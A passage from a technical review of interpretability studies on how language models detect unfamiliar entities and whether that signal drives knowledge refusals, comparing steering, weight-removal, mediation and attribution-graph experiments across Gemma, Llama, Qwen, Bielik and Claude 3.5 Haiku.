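Even when a signal passes all these tests, it can be unclear whether it marks recognition of a name or knowledge of facts. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing entities that a model recognizes but knows little about, such as the hacking contest whose challenges GPT-4o made up. Ferrando and colleagues classify such an entity as unknown if every answer is wrong and exclude it if one is right. Their latents could therefore depend on recognition, stored attributes or both.

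Results from the Bielik models hint that the signal reflects recognition rather than knowledge of facts. In the smallest model, a probe separated well-known from invented athletes with a score of 0.991, although a strict judge did not find the model reliably correct about any of the 42 well-known athletes. KEEN, by contrast, is trained to predict the model's accuracy on questions, so its direction may be closer to knowledge of facts. These studies do not establish that an SAE latent, a dispersion score and a probe for question accuracy all measure the same thing. Brzezinka warns that even probes built the same way for different model families may depend on different representations, despite similar accuracy and similar layers.

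A probe can separate known from unknown entities well even if the model does not use the signal, which is why Ferrando and colleagues turned to steering. The probe for Bielik-11B scored 0.934 at separating real from invented names, but the model never declined to answer in 1,600 samples, 400 of which were about invented people and places.

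## Steering and removal: does the signal control refusal?

In Brzezinka's tests, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, like Bielik-11B, never declined to answer, although their activations also separate real names from invented ones. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time for real people but only 3% for real cities. A familiarity signal is therefore not enough to make a model decline, and the kind of question matters too. To test whether the signal contributes at all, researchers change it and count knowledge refusals, in which a model declines because it lacks information rather than for safety reasons. Two such experiments changed refusal rates greatly, but a third, which used the same model as one of them, largely failed.

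### Steering and weight removal in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version of Gemma 2, which has only learned to predict text. They tested the latents in the chat version, which Google had trained further to follow instructions and, in some cases, to decline rather than make something up. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and searched its answers for typical refusal phrases, such as "I don't have access to real-time information". To steer the model, they added a latent's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's instruction.

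Without steering, the model declined some questions about each of the four entity types. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all of them, and could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The known-entity latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss. Steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength tested whether any large change to the activations would make the model decline.

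Removing the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes into the residual stream sharply reduced refusals. This suggests that refusal depends on the direction, but the removal affects every layer and token, so the drop could come from a later use of the direction, such as in wording a refusal. The random latents were a control only for steering, so it is also unclear how much removing another direction would reduce refusals.

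The effects were weaker in larger models. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B already declined so many questions about unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised its refusal rate and removing the direction lowered it, but steering with the known-entity latent did not lower it.

The SAEs and the selected latents came from the base models, yet the directions also changed how the chat models behaved. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the signal existed before chat training, and that chat training then linked it to refusal. This would also explain how other model families can have the signal without ever refusing, since their later training may not have created the link.

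Steering with the latents also affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B favored "Yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity latent weakened this preference for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent strengthened it slightly for unknown ones.

A weakness of the experiment is the dose. Ferrando and colleagues chose a steering coefficient α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector in those layers. If the added direction is at a right angle to the original vector, the result is

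$$\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$$

times as long as before, and the addition accounts for 80% of its squared length. Because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, everything else in the vector shrinks to less than half its usual strength.

In their example, the unsteered model made up Berlin when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a steering coefficient of 100 it still answered "Germany", but it declined at 200, 300 and 400. At 500 it introduced Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declined again. From 700 it started to ask for the correct spelling or change the name, and at 1,200 it produced a word fragment followed by an apology. This is only one question, but it suggests that refusal doesn't simply increase with the coefficient and that the usual coefficient is not far from where the text breaks down.

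### Smaller doses in Gemma-4

Brzezinka ran a steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the models in his refusal tests that declines by itself. He used the athletes from his first dataset: 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented. His familiarity direction is the average activation for the well-known athletes minus the average for the other two groups, at the last token of the prompt in layer 30. He scaled it to length 1 and added it during generation as

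$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}} \cdot d$$

where 3,840 is the number of dimensions. A dose of 8 therefore adds a vector 13% as long as the activation, and a dose of 24 adds one 39% as long. These are much smaller than the doses in Gemma 2, but he added them at every token position, including those of the answer itself.

| Athletes | Refusal rate without steering | Toward familiar (α = 8) | Toward unfamiliar (α = −24) |
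|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | – |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | – |

The refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had declined to describe. Refusal rose or fell steadily across the 13 doses, unlike in the Barnhorst example. Sampling five answers per question, instead of always taking the most likely token, hardly changed the results.

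Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal. At the steering strengths where the familiarity direction reached its full effect, they made every answer empty, repetitive, non-Polish or jumbled, while no answer steered along the familiarity direction failed the checks for these faults. The effect therefore doesn't come just from adding a long vector. However, Brzezinka notes that random directions are a coarse control, because a direction that breaks the text can't show whether another meaningful direction would also change refusal.

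The direction separates famous athletes from a mixture of obscure and invented ones, so it could partly reflect popularity or the form of the names as well as familiarity. He also tested the steering on the same athletes he had used to build the direction. A version built from some of the athletes separated the others about equally well (AUROC 0.800 against 0.802), but he did not repeat the steering on held-out athletes.

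Using only unfamiliar athletes, Brzezinka built a separate refusal direction in layer 44 by subtracting the average activation when the model answered from the average when it declined. Its cosine with the familiarity direction was −0.14. The sign is negative as expected, since one direction points toward familiar names and the other toward declining. The relation is weak but unlikely to be chance, because cosines between random pairs of directions have a standard deviation of 0.016.

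Steering away from refusal along this later direction lowered the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. Steering toward refusal raised it by only 0.05 to 0.07, perhaps because it was already high. But steering also had no effect on well-known athletes, whose refusal rate could have risen much further. The familiarity direction thus influenced refusal more than the direction built from refusals did.

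Familiarity steering changed refusals even where familiarity barely predicted them, though Brzezinka had expected it to have no effect there. Among well-known athletes, his dispersion measure predicted which ones the model would decline to discuss with an AUROC of 0.955. Among unfamiliar athletes, its AUROC was only about 0.6, while activations in late layers predicted refusals at 0.96–0.98. A direction can therefore change a behavior even if it barely predicts when that behavior occurs without steering.

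### Perfect separation without control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (June 2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues reported the opposite problem in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe on the last token of the prompt separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). In their steering tests, the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

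The difference-of-means direction also separated the groups perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often. Galeone and colleagues do not report the refusal rates or steering strength for this test, or what happened when they subtracted the direction. They also tried an SAE latent in layer 22 that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change refusals, but the model gave two fewer correct answers about real things. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the two groups did not change the model's behavior.

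Galeone and colleagues had more success with directions taken from the model's output vocabulary. A transformer's last step compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more likely. They averaged the vectors of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately" and "There", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". They call the result a detection direction because it also separates real from invented things. When they added it in layers 20 to 25, scaled to about a fifth of the residual stream's length, the share of made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40%. The model did not wrongly decline any of the 50 questions about real things.

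They built a refusal direction in the same way from words like "cannot", then rotated the detection direction 15° toward it to combine the two. Steering with the rotated direction raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as a nonexistent treaty. It caused one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. These tests did not include the unrotated direction, so it is unclear whether the rotation helped. In an earlier test with 20 invented names, the refusal rate was 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated detection direction and 90% with the rotated one, so the rotation added only one refusal.

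Unsteered models can also distinguish known from unknown entities without acting on the difference. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), the models' activations separate the two kinds of entity and predict how specific the coming answer will be. For an unknown entity, a model could give a vaguer but true answer, such as that Paide is a town. But the models strongly preferred specific answers even when a correct general one was available.

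*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a possible reason for such gaps. A layer can contain information in a form that the model's output step cannot read directly. The paper measures this by comparing how often the output step predicts the right token from a layer's activations before and after a small trained network transforms them. If the transformation helps a lot, steering at that layer is unlikely to work. A familiarity probe could therefore be accurate at a layer where steering does little.

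### The angle between detection and refusal

Galeone and colleagues describe the gap between detection and refusal as an angle. Their vocabulary directions for detection and refusal have a cosine of 0.12, or an angle of about 83°. The difference-of-means direction and the refusal direction have a cosine of −0.06. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have cosines around 0.02.

The value of 0.12 may largely come from the choice of words. These are the two lists:

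| Direction | Words added | Words subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

"I" is on the added side of both lists and "The" on the subtracted side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. Suppose that all the word vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other. Each shared word would then contribute 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 to the dot product, with a minus sign for "It", and the cosine would be

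$$\frac{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}-\frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\frac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\frac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

Real word vectors are not at right angles, so this doesn't prove that the overlap explains the result. But the overlap would account for two findings that Galeone and colleagues interpret as signs of a general pattern. The cosine was almost identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (0.1197 and 0.1200), and it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four chat models from three families, all tested with the same words. Measuring the cosine again with lists that share no words would show how much of it remains.

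Even if the cosine is accurate, it does not explain why steering failed. The familiarity and refusal directions were about as far from parallel in Gemma-4-12B, yet steering along the familiarity direction still moved refusal from one extreme to the other. Steering along a direction can cause refusal even if that direction does not point toward refusal, because later layers can turn the change into a quite different one in the residual stream.

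Galeone and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a comparison with output format. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped the answer in markdown code fences. Adding a single vocabulary direction removed the fences every time, and the same direction could also be used to tell the two formats apart. But it was nearly perpendicular to a direction built from the average activations for the two formats. Galeone and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the cosine between the two directions predicts whether a behavior can be steered.

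Galeone and colleagues still regard detection and action as separate processes. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declined all their questions about invented things, while Gemma 2 2B made up most of its answers. But Llama answered questions about real things, so some information about which things are real must affect its refusals. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that this information may travel along a path their directions do not capture. Their results show that these directions are not the whole path, but do not show that detection and refusal are unconnected.

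### Why the steering results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Ferrando and colleagues | Brzezinka | Galeone and colleagues, difference of means | Galeone and colleagues, SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Layer | 13 (known), 15 (unknown) | 30 | not given | 22 |
| Tokens steered | end of name and of instruction | all | not given | not given |
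| Dose | about 2 times the residual length | 0.13–0.39 times the residual length at the doses above | not given | up to 50 times the latent's activation |
| Unfamiliar entities | from Wikidata | obscure and invented athletes | invented places, science and culture | invented places, science and culture |
| Effect on refusal | almost 100% with the unknown latent | 0% to 100% | fewer refusals | none |

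The SAE latent may have failed because of its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, important attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity are in layers 18 and 20. A change in layer 15 can affect them, but a change in layer 22 comes too late. Galeone and colleagues' vocabulary directions did work in layers 20 to 25, perhaps because they act directly on the first word of the answer rather than through fact retrieval.

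The size of the intervention could also matter. Ferrando and colleagues added a fixed amount to the residual stream regardless of the latent's activation. Amplification multiplies the existing activation, so it does nothing where the latent is inactive. Where the activation is small, fifty times its value may still be less than twice the length of the residual stream. Galeone and colleagues don't report the size of the added vector, so the two interventions can't be compared on size.

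For the difference-of-means direction, the choice of questions is a more likely explanation. Names like Norlandia look invented, and the length of a name's input vector separated real from invented names with 83% accuracy before the model had processed anything. The average difference between the groups could largely reflect spelling or other features of the prompts. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separated common from obscure real entities, with an AUROC of 0.993. This supports a familiarity signal somewhere in the model, but it doesn't show that the difference of means isolates it. Half of Brzezinka's unfamiliar group were real people, and he asked the same question about every athlete, which limits these prompt differences.

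The difference-of-means method can work. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and called the question known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the question, then trained one layer to shift its output toward "unknown" for unknown questions and toward "known" for known ones. The trained models attempted about 30–40% fewer of the questions they could not answer.

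The method changed the refusal rate on known questions only slightly. On TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, the rate fell from 7.9% before training to 7.3% after. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, it rose from 18.2% to 19.9%, and accuracy on known questions fell from 91% to 85%. But Yang and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model could answer them, rather than entities by whether the model recognized them. They also trained the layer to respond to the difference, so their result shows that a model can learn to use such a signal, but not that it used one before training.

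Model size cannot explain the conflicting results on Gemma 2 2B, since both teams used the same chat model. The two teams largely agree on the 9-billion-parameter version, where Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects and Galeone and colleagues found the model resistant to their steering.

The explanations based on layer, steering strength and choice of questions remain untested. A direct test would add Ferrando and colleagues' latent and Galeone and colleagues' directions to the model's activations on the same questions, at the same layers and tokens, using vectors of the same length. It would also subtract the difference-of-means direction to see whether refusals increase.

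### From steering to the model's ordinary computation

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can change refusal, but the model may not normally use that direction to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a latent has an activation of 20 on unknown names and steering raises it to 400. Later layers then receive an input that ordinary text never produces, and they may respond through connections that play no part in ordinary refusals. Without steering, the model might decline a question about Torvekal, an invented city, because of a different signal.

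Showing that the model uses the latent requires evidence of mediation, meaning that an unknown name affects refusal through the latent. An unknown name should change the latent's activation, a change of that size should change refusal, and preventing the change should weaken the name's effect on refusal. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this for the two latents of Ferrando and colleagues in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

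They paired questions about known and unknown entities and exchanged the latent's values between them. What they call installation gives a question about Tokyo, for example, the value that the latent has for Torvekal. Removal gives the question about Torvekal the value for Tokyo. If *Y(c, z)* is the refusal rate for question *c* with the latent set to *z*, and 0 and 1 stand for the known and the unknown entity, the two effects are

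$$\rho_{install} = \frac{E[Y(c_0,z_1) - Y(c_0,z_0)]}{\Delta} \qquad \rho_{remove} = \frac{E[Y(c_1,z_1) - Y(c_1,z_0)]}{\Delta}$$

where *E* is the average over pairs and Δ is the natural difference in refusal between unknown and known entities. If a model declined 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones, Δ would be 50 points. An installation that raised refusals for known entities from 10% to 15% would then reproduce a tenth of the natural difference.

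Another test is downstream rescue. Researchers change an earlier part of the computation so that both the latent and the refusals change, then restore only the latent and measure how much of the original behavior returns. If much of it returns, the earlier change affected refusal through the latent.

Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect of the unknown-entity latent. But refusals barely changed when they set the latent within its natural range, and increased only when they pushed it beyond that range. Swapping values between paired questions also transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference in refusal, for both the known- and unknown-entity latents. Their tests could detect effects of natural size, because an independently built refusal direction produced such effects.

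The known-entity latent also failed a test of factual recall. Models answer more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. Che and Li asked questions using the alias and set the latent to the value it takes for the common name, but the model did not regain the lost accuracy.

These results suggest that Gemma 2 2B declines to answer mostly for reasons other than the activation of these two latents, at least at the token where Che and Li changed that activation. A familiarity signal could still be spread over many latents, so Che and Li also tested difference-of-means directions between known and unknown entities, at the last token of the name in layer 15. They found different patterns in two models.

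| Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | strong | weak | weak |
| Gemma 2 2B | weak | stronger | weak |

In Llama, giving a known entity the direction's value for an unknown one made the model behave much more as it does for unknown entities, but giving an unknown entity the known value had little effect. In Gemma, Che and Li found that removing the unknown value had a larger effect than supplying it. This would be expected if refusal in Gemma requires several signals together, since removing one would prevent refusal but adding one would not be enough to cause it. The Llama results are harder to explain. If any one of several signals could cause refusal, removing one would do little, but restoring one should bring the refusals back, and it did not.

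The removal result for Gemma is also easier to reconcile with Ferrando and colleagues' removal experiment than the single-latent results are. Removing a direction from all the weights affects every layer and every token, while Che and Li changed a latent only at the name. The direction could matter for refusal at a later token even if its value at the name does not.

Che and Li's tests also have limits. Each latent's value comes from a real question, but writing that value into another question can still produce a combination of activations that no real text would. The method used to write in the value also matters. When Che and Li tested features for subject-verb agreement in another model, two methods of setting the same values gave clearly different results.

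Steering was most effective on Gemma-4-12B, but there is still no evidence that the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered. Brzezinka added the direction throughout the answer, so it could have affected the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to decline. He proposes steering only at the prompt, on athletes not used to build the direction, or testing for mediation. A swap like Che and Li's, replacing each athlete's familiarity value with one from another real prompt, would show how much of the gap in refusal rates (24% for famous athletes, 73% for unfamiliar ones) depends on the direction.

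## Tracing the path from recognition to an answer

Steering can show that a direction changes an answer, but not which parts of the model pass the change on. Researchers have traced two parts of this path, in different models and with different methods. Ferrando and colleagues found that in Gemma 2, the signal for unfamiliar names makes later layers attend less to the name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model has a default tendency to decline to answer, which familiar names suppress.

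### Activation patching

Ferrando and colleagues first looked for the places in Gemma 2 that carry a fact from the name to the answer. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model predicts that a known basketball player plays for the Lakers and that an unknown one plays for the Warriors. The researchers take one activation from the known player's run, write it into the same place in the unknown player's run, let the model finish, and compute

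$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(z_{Lakers} - z_{Warriors})\ \text{in the patched run}}{(z_{Lakers} - z_{Warriors})\ \text{in the known player's run}}$$

Here *z* is a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. A recovery of 1 means patching this activation alone restored the model's prediction for the known player, and 0 means the two teams have equal logits. Without patching, the value is negative because the Warriors have the higher logit.

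Repeating this across layers and tokens gives a map of where the fact travels. Each attention sublayer has several heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. In both sizes of Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token, and later heads move attributes from there to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues traced much the same route in GPT-2 and GPT-J. However, the copied activation contains the fact along with any sign of familiarity, so the map doesn't show where recognition takes effect.

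### Attention to familiar and unfamiliar names

Two of the later heads in Gemma 2 2B, L18H5 (head 5 in layer 18) and L20H3, extract attributes for all four types of entity. For the German town of Detmold, L20H3 promotes "German", "Germany" and "Westfalen", while L18H5 promotes "Westfalen" but also "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "Jamaican" and "Reggae". Both heads attend more to the last token of the name when the entity is known.

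In the standard form of attention, the weight that a head at position *i* gives to token *j* is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}} \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The query *q* comes from the residual stream at the position that receives the information, the key *k* comes from the token that supplies it, and both have *d_h* dimensions. Adding a direction to the residual stream at a name changes the name's key. If this lowers the name's attention score by 2, its attention weight relative to every other token falls by a factor of about 7, and the head passes on much less information about the entity.

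Ferrando and colleagues suspected that their latents affect attention in this way, so they tested it by steering at the last token of the name. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention to the name even when the entity was known, and the known-entity latent raised it for unknown entities. They then compared each latent with ten random SAE latents on 100 prompts. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the familiarity latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

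| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the best unknown-entity latent failed nearly every comparison, but the second-best passed nine. The steering strength in the Gemma models was 100, at most a quarter of what Ferrando and colleagues used to change refusals, so this result depends less on extreme activations. It does not prove that the latents act on the key directly, because layers between the latent and the heads could also alter the key.

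Lower attention would explain why a model fails to produce a fact, but not why it then apologizes instead of guessing. In the Barnhorst example, the model answered "Germany" at a strength of 100. Raising attention with the known-entity latent barely lowered the refusal rate in Gemma 2 2B and did not lower it in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be because attending more to an unfamiliar name cannot supply a fact the model never stored.

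The attention result shows what steering with the known-entity latent can do, but not whether the latent regulates recall in ordinary use. Che and Li's test with rare aliases suggests that it does not, because restoring the latent's usual value did not restore accuracy.

Steering also slightly shifted the yes-or-no answers of both Gemma 2 9B and the smaller model when they were asked whether they were sure they knew an entity. A model can answer this question without retrieving a birthplace or release date, so the signal may affect the answer by a path that bypasses attribute extraction. But the heads that extract attributes could still be involved if the model is more likely to answer "Yes" when more information about the entity reaches the end of the prompt.

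### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied the refusal itself. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper, replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that is easier to interpret. The transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the MLPs' output instead of reconstructing an activation. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, which correspond to an SAE's latents.

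For a single prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement model and the original model. They compute how strongly each active feature influences other features and the next token. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features linked by their effects. They remove the weak links, group features with related meanings by hand, and test the explanation by changing features in the original model.

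One example is Michael Batkin, a name that Haiku does not recognize. Without the chat format, the model completed a sentence about the sport he plays with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and gave no sport. In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sports push toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect. These "can't answer" features get part of their input from features that are active in nearly every chat, so the tendency to decline is present whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because a general feature for first names helps activate them.

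When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The answer comes through separate paths, one from the Jordan features to basketball and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. Familiarity removes an obstacle to answering, but the circuit includes no check that the model has the right answer.

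That gap could explain a mistake Haiku made about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Asked to name one of his papers, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Haiku declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Recognizing Karpathy's name apparently suppressed the refusal even though Haiku could not name one of his papers, and it then produced a plausible title from his field.

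The interventions on these features mostly support this explanation.

| Question | Usual response | Change to known-answer and known-entity features | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | basketball | inhibited | sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | declines | activated | a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | declines | activated | makes up an answer |
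| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | names the wrong paper | strongly inhibited | declines |

However, activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan did not make the model decline to answer. The proposed circuit could explain this, since the known-answer features would still be inhibiting the "can't answer" group, but Lindsey and colleagues considered the result unexpected. They also had to change the features far beyond their ordinary values to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The intervention evidence therefore has the same weakness as steering in Gemma 2.

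Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about calling this self-knowledge. The model may only be guessing from a name's familiarity that it probably knows the answer. Small models often give wrong answers about popular subjects, but the Karpathy example cannot show how many of those errors come from such guesses.

### What attribution graphs can miss

The evidence for the circuit comes mainly from four names, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their case studies from prompts where the method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe the cases as existence proofs, which can show that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt but not how often it determines whether Haiku answers. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on more names.

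Even for those four names, the graph describes the replacement model and only suggests what happens in Haiku. The labels also depend on judgment, because a person reads texts on which a feature is active, calls it "known answer", and merges it with others that seem similar. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels before intervening, to make it harder to fit them to the results. Some agreement between graph and intervention is also automatic, because their procedure holds activations before a chosen layer at values that the graph implies. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

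The most important omission for comparing Haiku with Gemma 2 is what causes the attention patterns. The replacement network replaces the MLPs but keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original run. If Haiku attends less to unfamiliar names, the graph includes the reduced attention but does not show what caused it.

Holding attention fixed can reverse the result of an intervention. In another case study, Haiku had begun to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions when Lindsey and colleagues switched off features that mark the start of a new sentence. With attention fixed, the model mostly went straight to a refusal, but when attention could respond to the change, it continued to comply.

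### Other models and other reasons to decline

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default, answering rather than declining. He asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some covered well-known facts, some covered obscure ones, and 488 covered events after the model's training data ended. The model declined 147 questions, all about these later events. It answered every question about older obscure facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong.

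Kazei also searched an SAE with 32,768 latents and found several that marked refusals, including one for the opening word "As", but none that marked made-up answers in general. He concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something in the question triggers a refusal. The trigger seems to be a recent date, since nearly all the later questions name a year and the refusals usually open with a reference to the model's knowledge cutoff. Kazei acknowledges that one SAE that reconstructs these activations only roughly may miss a signal for made-up answers. The pattern of refusals is therefore stronger evidence than the SAE search.

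Kazei contrasts Qwen with Claude, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 3B, which he describes as declining by default. This is doubtful for Gemma 2. Ferrando and colleagues showed that their latents can change refusals, but did not show that the model refuses by default, and Gemma 2 2B made up answers to most of Galeone and colleagues' questions about invented things. Llama declined 97.5% of the later questions that it did not answer correctly, but the years in those questions could also have triggered its refusals. Comparing the models' defaults would require questions with unfamiliar names and no dates.

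Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default. Meta describes a training stage that teaches Llama 3 to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, though the Gemma 2 report mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce made-up answers. The explanation is plausible, but comparing these three models cannot test it because they differ in many other ways.

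His steering results concern the last step of the path. He pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations toward refusal once, just before its first word, on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. With a push about 0.9 times as long as the activation, 97% of the answers opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the rest, the model began with a phrase such as "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how the answer begins, which was not enough to make the model decline most of these questions.

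Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at the same moment in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the most likely token that would begin an answer, *c*, with the most likely token that would begin a refusal, *a*:

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Each *v_k* is the direct contribution of one attention head or MLP, and κ collects the remaining terms. The sign of Δ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. So an unsteered model's first word predicts its answer much better than the forced openings did in Qwen.

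Nguyen and colleagues report that earlier components build up a preference for answering and that later ones push toward declining, often too weakly. These findings don't rule out the Haiku circuit, in which familiarity suppresses a default refusal, although they appear to contradict it. The questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the information needed, so the models could have been familiar with every name in them. Also, if an early feature inhibits a late refusal feature, the effect appears in the late component's direct contribution.

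Their labels for components can also be misleading. They trained a gate between 0 and 1 for each component to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A component counts as promoting an answer if its gate stays open when training also pushes all gates to close. Suppose a component adds nothing to Δ on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones. Its gate stays open because it helps the model decline at the right time, but it is then labeled as promoting an answer. Nguyen and colleagues note that the labels reflect a difference between the two sets of questions rather than the sign of a contribution. The split into early answering and late declining is therefore less certain than the finding that a small share of components, typically about 5%, matters most for Δ.

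Models also decline questions for reasons other than unfamiliar names, and these different reasons may lead to a common stage. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, replaced only the real entities in questions with fictional ones. They computed a difference-of-means direction in Qwen3-4B from 64 such pairs, and similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Steering in the middle layers with any of the three also affected the other kinds of refusal, while random vectors had no effect. The fictional-entity direction could both raise and lower the refusal rate on new questions about fictional entities, so the model must have declined some of them without steering. A recent date therefore does not seem to be the only trigger for refusal, at least in this larger Qwen model.

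*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 matched sets of four prompts and finds evidence that knowledge refusals and safety refusals share a stage in which the model commits to declining. Features specific to each type emerge sharply in the final layers. This fits the Haiku account, where the "can't answer" features are active both when the model lacks information and when it disputes a question's premise. A direction built from refusals may therefore carry little information about names.

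### Whether the two accounts are compatible

Ferrando and colleagues' account is about how a model retrieves a fact, and the Haiku circuit is about what allows it to answer. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model. With an invented city such as Torvekal, the heads that extract attributes would attend little to the name, and nothing would inhibit the default refusal. With Karpathy, the heads would retrieve his field of research and familiarity with his name would inhibit the refusal, so the model could make a plausible guess based on that field instead of refusing. No study has traced both mechanisms in one model, so this combination is a hypothesis.

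The accounts agree less about what happens by default. In Haiku, features for unfamiliar names are active by default, and recognizing a name turns them off. If the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B worked that way, it should be active on nearly every name that doesn't activate the known-entity latent. Yet at least 41% of the new song titles activated neither. The pair of latents that Ferrando and colleagues selected therefore does not behave like a default mechanism, though other latents in Gemma 2 could still form one.

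Che and Li's swaps also suggest that models differ. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the unfamiliar value had a larger effect than supplying it. Similarly, in Haiku, activating the known-answer features released an answer about Batkin, but activating the unfamiliar-name features did not block the answer about Jordan. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a default refusal that familiarity alone switches off. The studies are not strictly comparable, because Che and Li used values from real prompts and Lindsey and colleagues made much larger changes, but the results give little reason to expect the same circuit in every model.

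## Predicting wrong answers from familiarity

Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson but named a wrong one for Andrej Karpathy, who is better known. An error detector based on familiarity would presumably have flagged Batson, although the model made no mistake there, and missed the error about Karpathy. Its usefulness depends on how many wrong answers involve names the model barely recognizes, and on whether other information in the activations reveals the rest.

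### Two kinds of wrong answer

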